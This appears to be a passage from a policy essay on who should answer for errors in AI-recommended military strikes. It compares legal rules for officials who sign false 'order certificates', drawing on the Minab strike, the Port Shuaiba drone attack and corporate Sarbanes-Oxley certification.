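The Navy's 2017 collisions are a more mixed example. Aboard the destroyer John S. McCain, sailors accidentally moved control of the steering from one station to another and believed they had lost it. Ten sailors died when the ship hit a tanker. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, blamed poor Navy oversight and inadequate training, and found that the touch-screen design made errors more likely. The captain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The vice admiral lost his post but was not convicted of a crime.

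An officer who approves 200 AI recommendations in two hours could easily be blamed for an error in one of them because her signature is on the order, even though she may not have had the time or information to find the error. An order certificate could make this worse by giving investigators a document with her name on it and none from anyone above her.

Supporters of the corporate model can reply that Sarbanes-Oxley requires the chief executive and finance chief to sign the certificate, not the clerk who recorded the pump sale. These executives must take responsibility for the controls because they can hire more accountants, buy better software or delay a product. By that logic, the people who should answer for an AI-executed order include those who decided how it would be checked.

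At the Pentagon, several people share those decisions. The under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs approve covered weapons. The senior official who puts a system into service would sign its certificate. A regional commander decides how many people review the targets and how quickly. The defence secretary has a lot of influence over the staff available to test systems and protect civilians. Congress provides the money, but the Constitution protects its members from prosecution for their votes.

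Minab shows why it matters to examine officials this senior. According to the Los Angeles Times, Hegseth had cut the staff of several Pentagon civilian-harm reduction teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the school before the strike. A review was not mandatory and might not have found the mistake. But a chief executive who had dismissed nine of ten internal auditors would struggle to certify that her controls were effective without explaining what had replaced the auditors.

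The officials with the most control over funding and staff are also the hardest to punish. If a colonel is easier to punish than a cabinet secretary, investigators may concentrate on the colonel, regardless of who is responsible under the certificate.

### Three rules for a false certificate

A government that introduced order certificates would have to decide when to dismiss or imprison an official for signing a false one. It could require proof that she knew it was false, require proof that she was reckless, or remove her from office whenever an important statement in the certificate turned out to be wrong.

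| Rule | Asking questions | Reporting weaknesses | Approving orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Discouraged, since a bad answer creates liability | Unwelcome to the signer | Little effect |
| Recklessness | Encouraged, up to a defensible inquiry | Mixed, since written warnings become evidence | More caution when a warning is unresolved |
| No-fault loss of office | Strongly encouraged | Welcome before approval, unwelcome after a mistake | Discouraged, even when the risk is justified |

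Under the knowledge rule, an official who suspects a fault is safer if nobody confirms it. The certificate reduces this problem by requiring her to attach answers from six people, but she could still ask them questions that are unlikely to reveal the fault. A recklessness rule would let a court punish her for ignoring a clear warning. It would protect her if she looked into the warning and made a reasonable decision that turned out badly. She might still let her staff know that she prefers to hear bad news by telephone, to avoid a written record. This is one reason for the sub-certifiers to send their answers to the inspector general before the attack.

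The no-fault rule gives her the strongest reason to ask questions, but under it she could lose her post through bad luck. Suppose one operation in ten has a hidden fault that would make her certificate false, and careful questioning finds 70 percent of these faults in time. If she asks nothing, the chance that at least one of ten certificates is false is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. If she questions everyone carefully, the risk per operation falls to 3 percent, and the chance over ten operations falls to 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26 percent. She would have about one chance in four of losing her post even after doing everything right, and the easiest way to keep it would be to approve fewer orders.

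Refusing can also lead to deaths. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Associated Press' *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* reports that several soldiers said they had tried to obtain a counter-drone system before the attack, and one said the Army had called it "not a priority" for the site. The Army's review concluded that the Army had made every effort to protect the soldiers, and the readable parts recommend no discipline. A rule that punishes only false approvals would not apply to an official who wrongly refused a defensive system.

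The people below the signer also have to be willing to speak. Officers told The Atlantic that military leaders had ignored repeated warnings of a drone attack on Port Shuaiba. Several who had tried to raise the alarm have since lost their jobs or had to retire early, according to The New Republic's *Pentagon Scrambles After Hegseth Accused of Ignoring Key Iran Intel*. The Pentagon called the suggestion that the military was unprepared "disgusting", and the article does not establish that the officers left because of their warnings. But officers who believe that was the reason will be reluctant to report a weakness, just as companies that disclosed theirs had little to gain from doing so. Whichever rule applied to the signer, her sub-certifiers would need protection from retaliation.

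Recklessness is probably the best rule for the order certificate, because the official has limited time and depends on other people's answers. The no-fault rule suits the system certificate better. Its signer has months to examine the evidence and can keep the system out of service, and the penalty, losing her post, is much milder than prison. But a no-fault rule gives her and her superiors a reason to deny that anything went wrong, so someone outside the chain of command would have to decide whether a strike had hit the wrong target and publish the answer. After Minab, the findings went to Central Command, which had carried out the strike.
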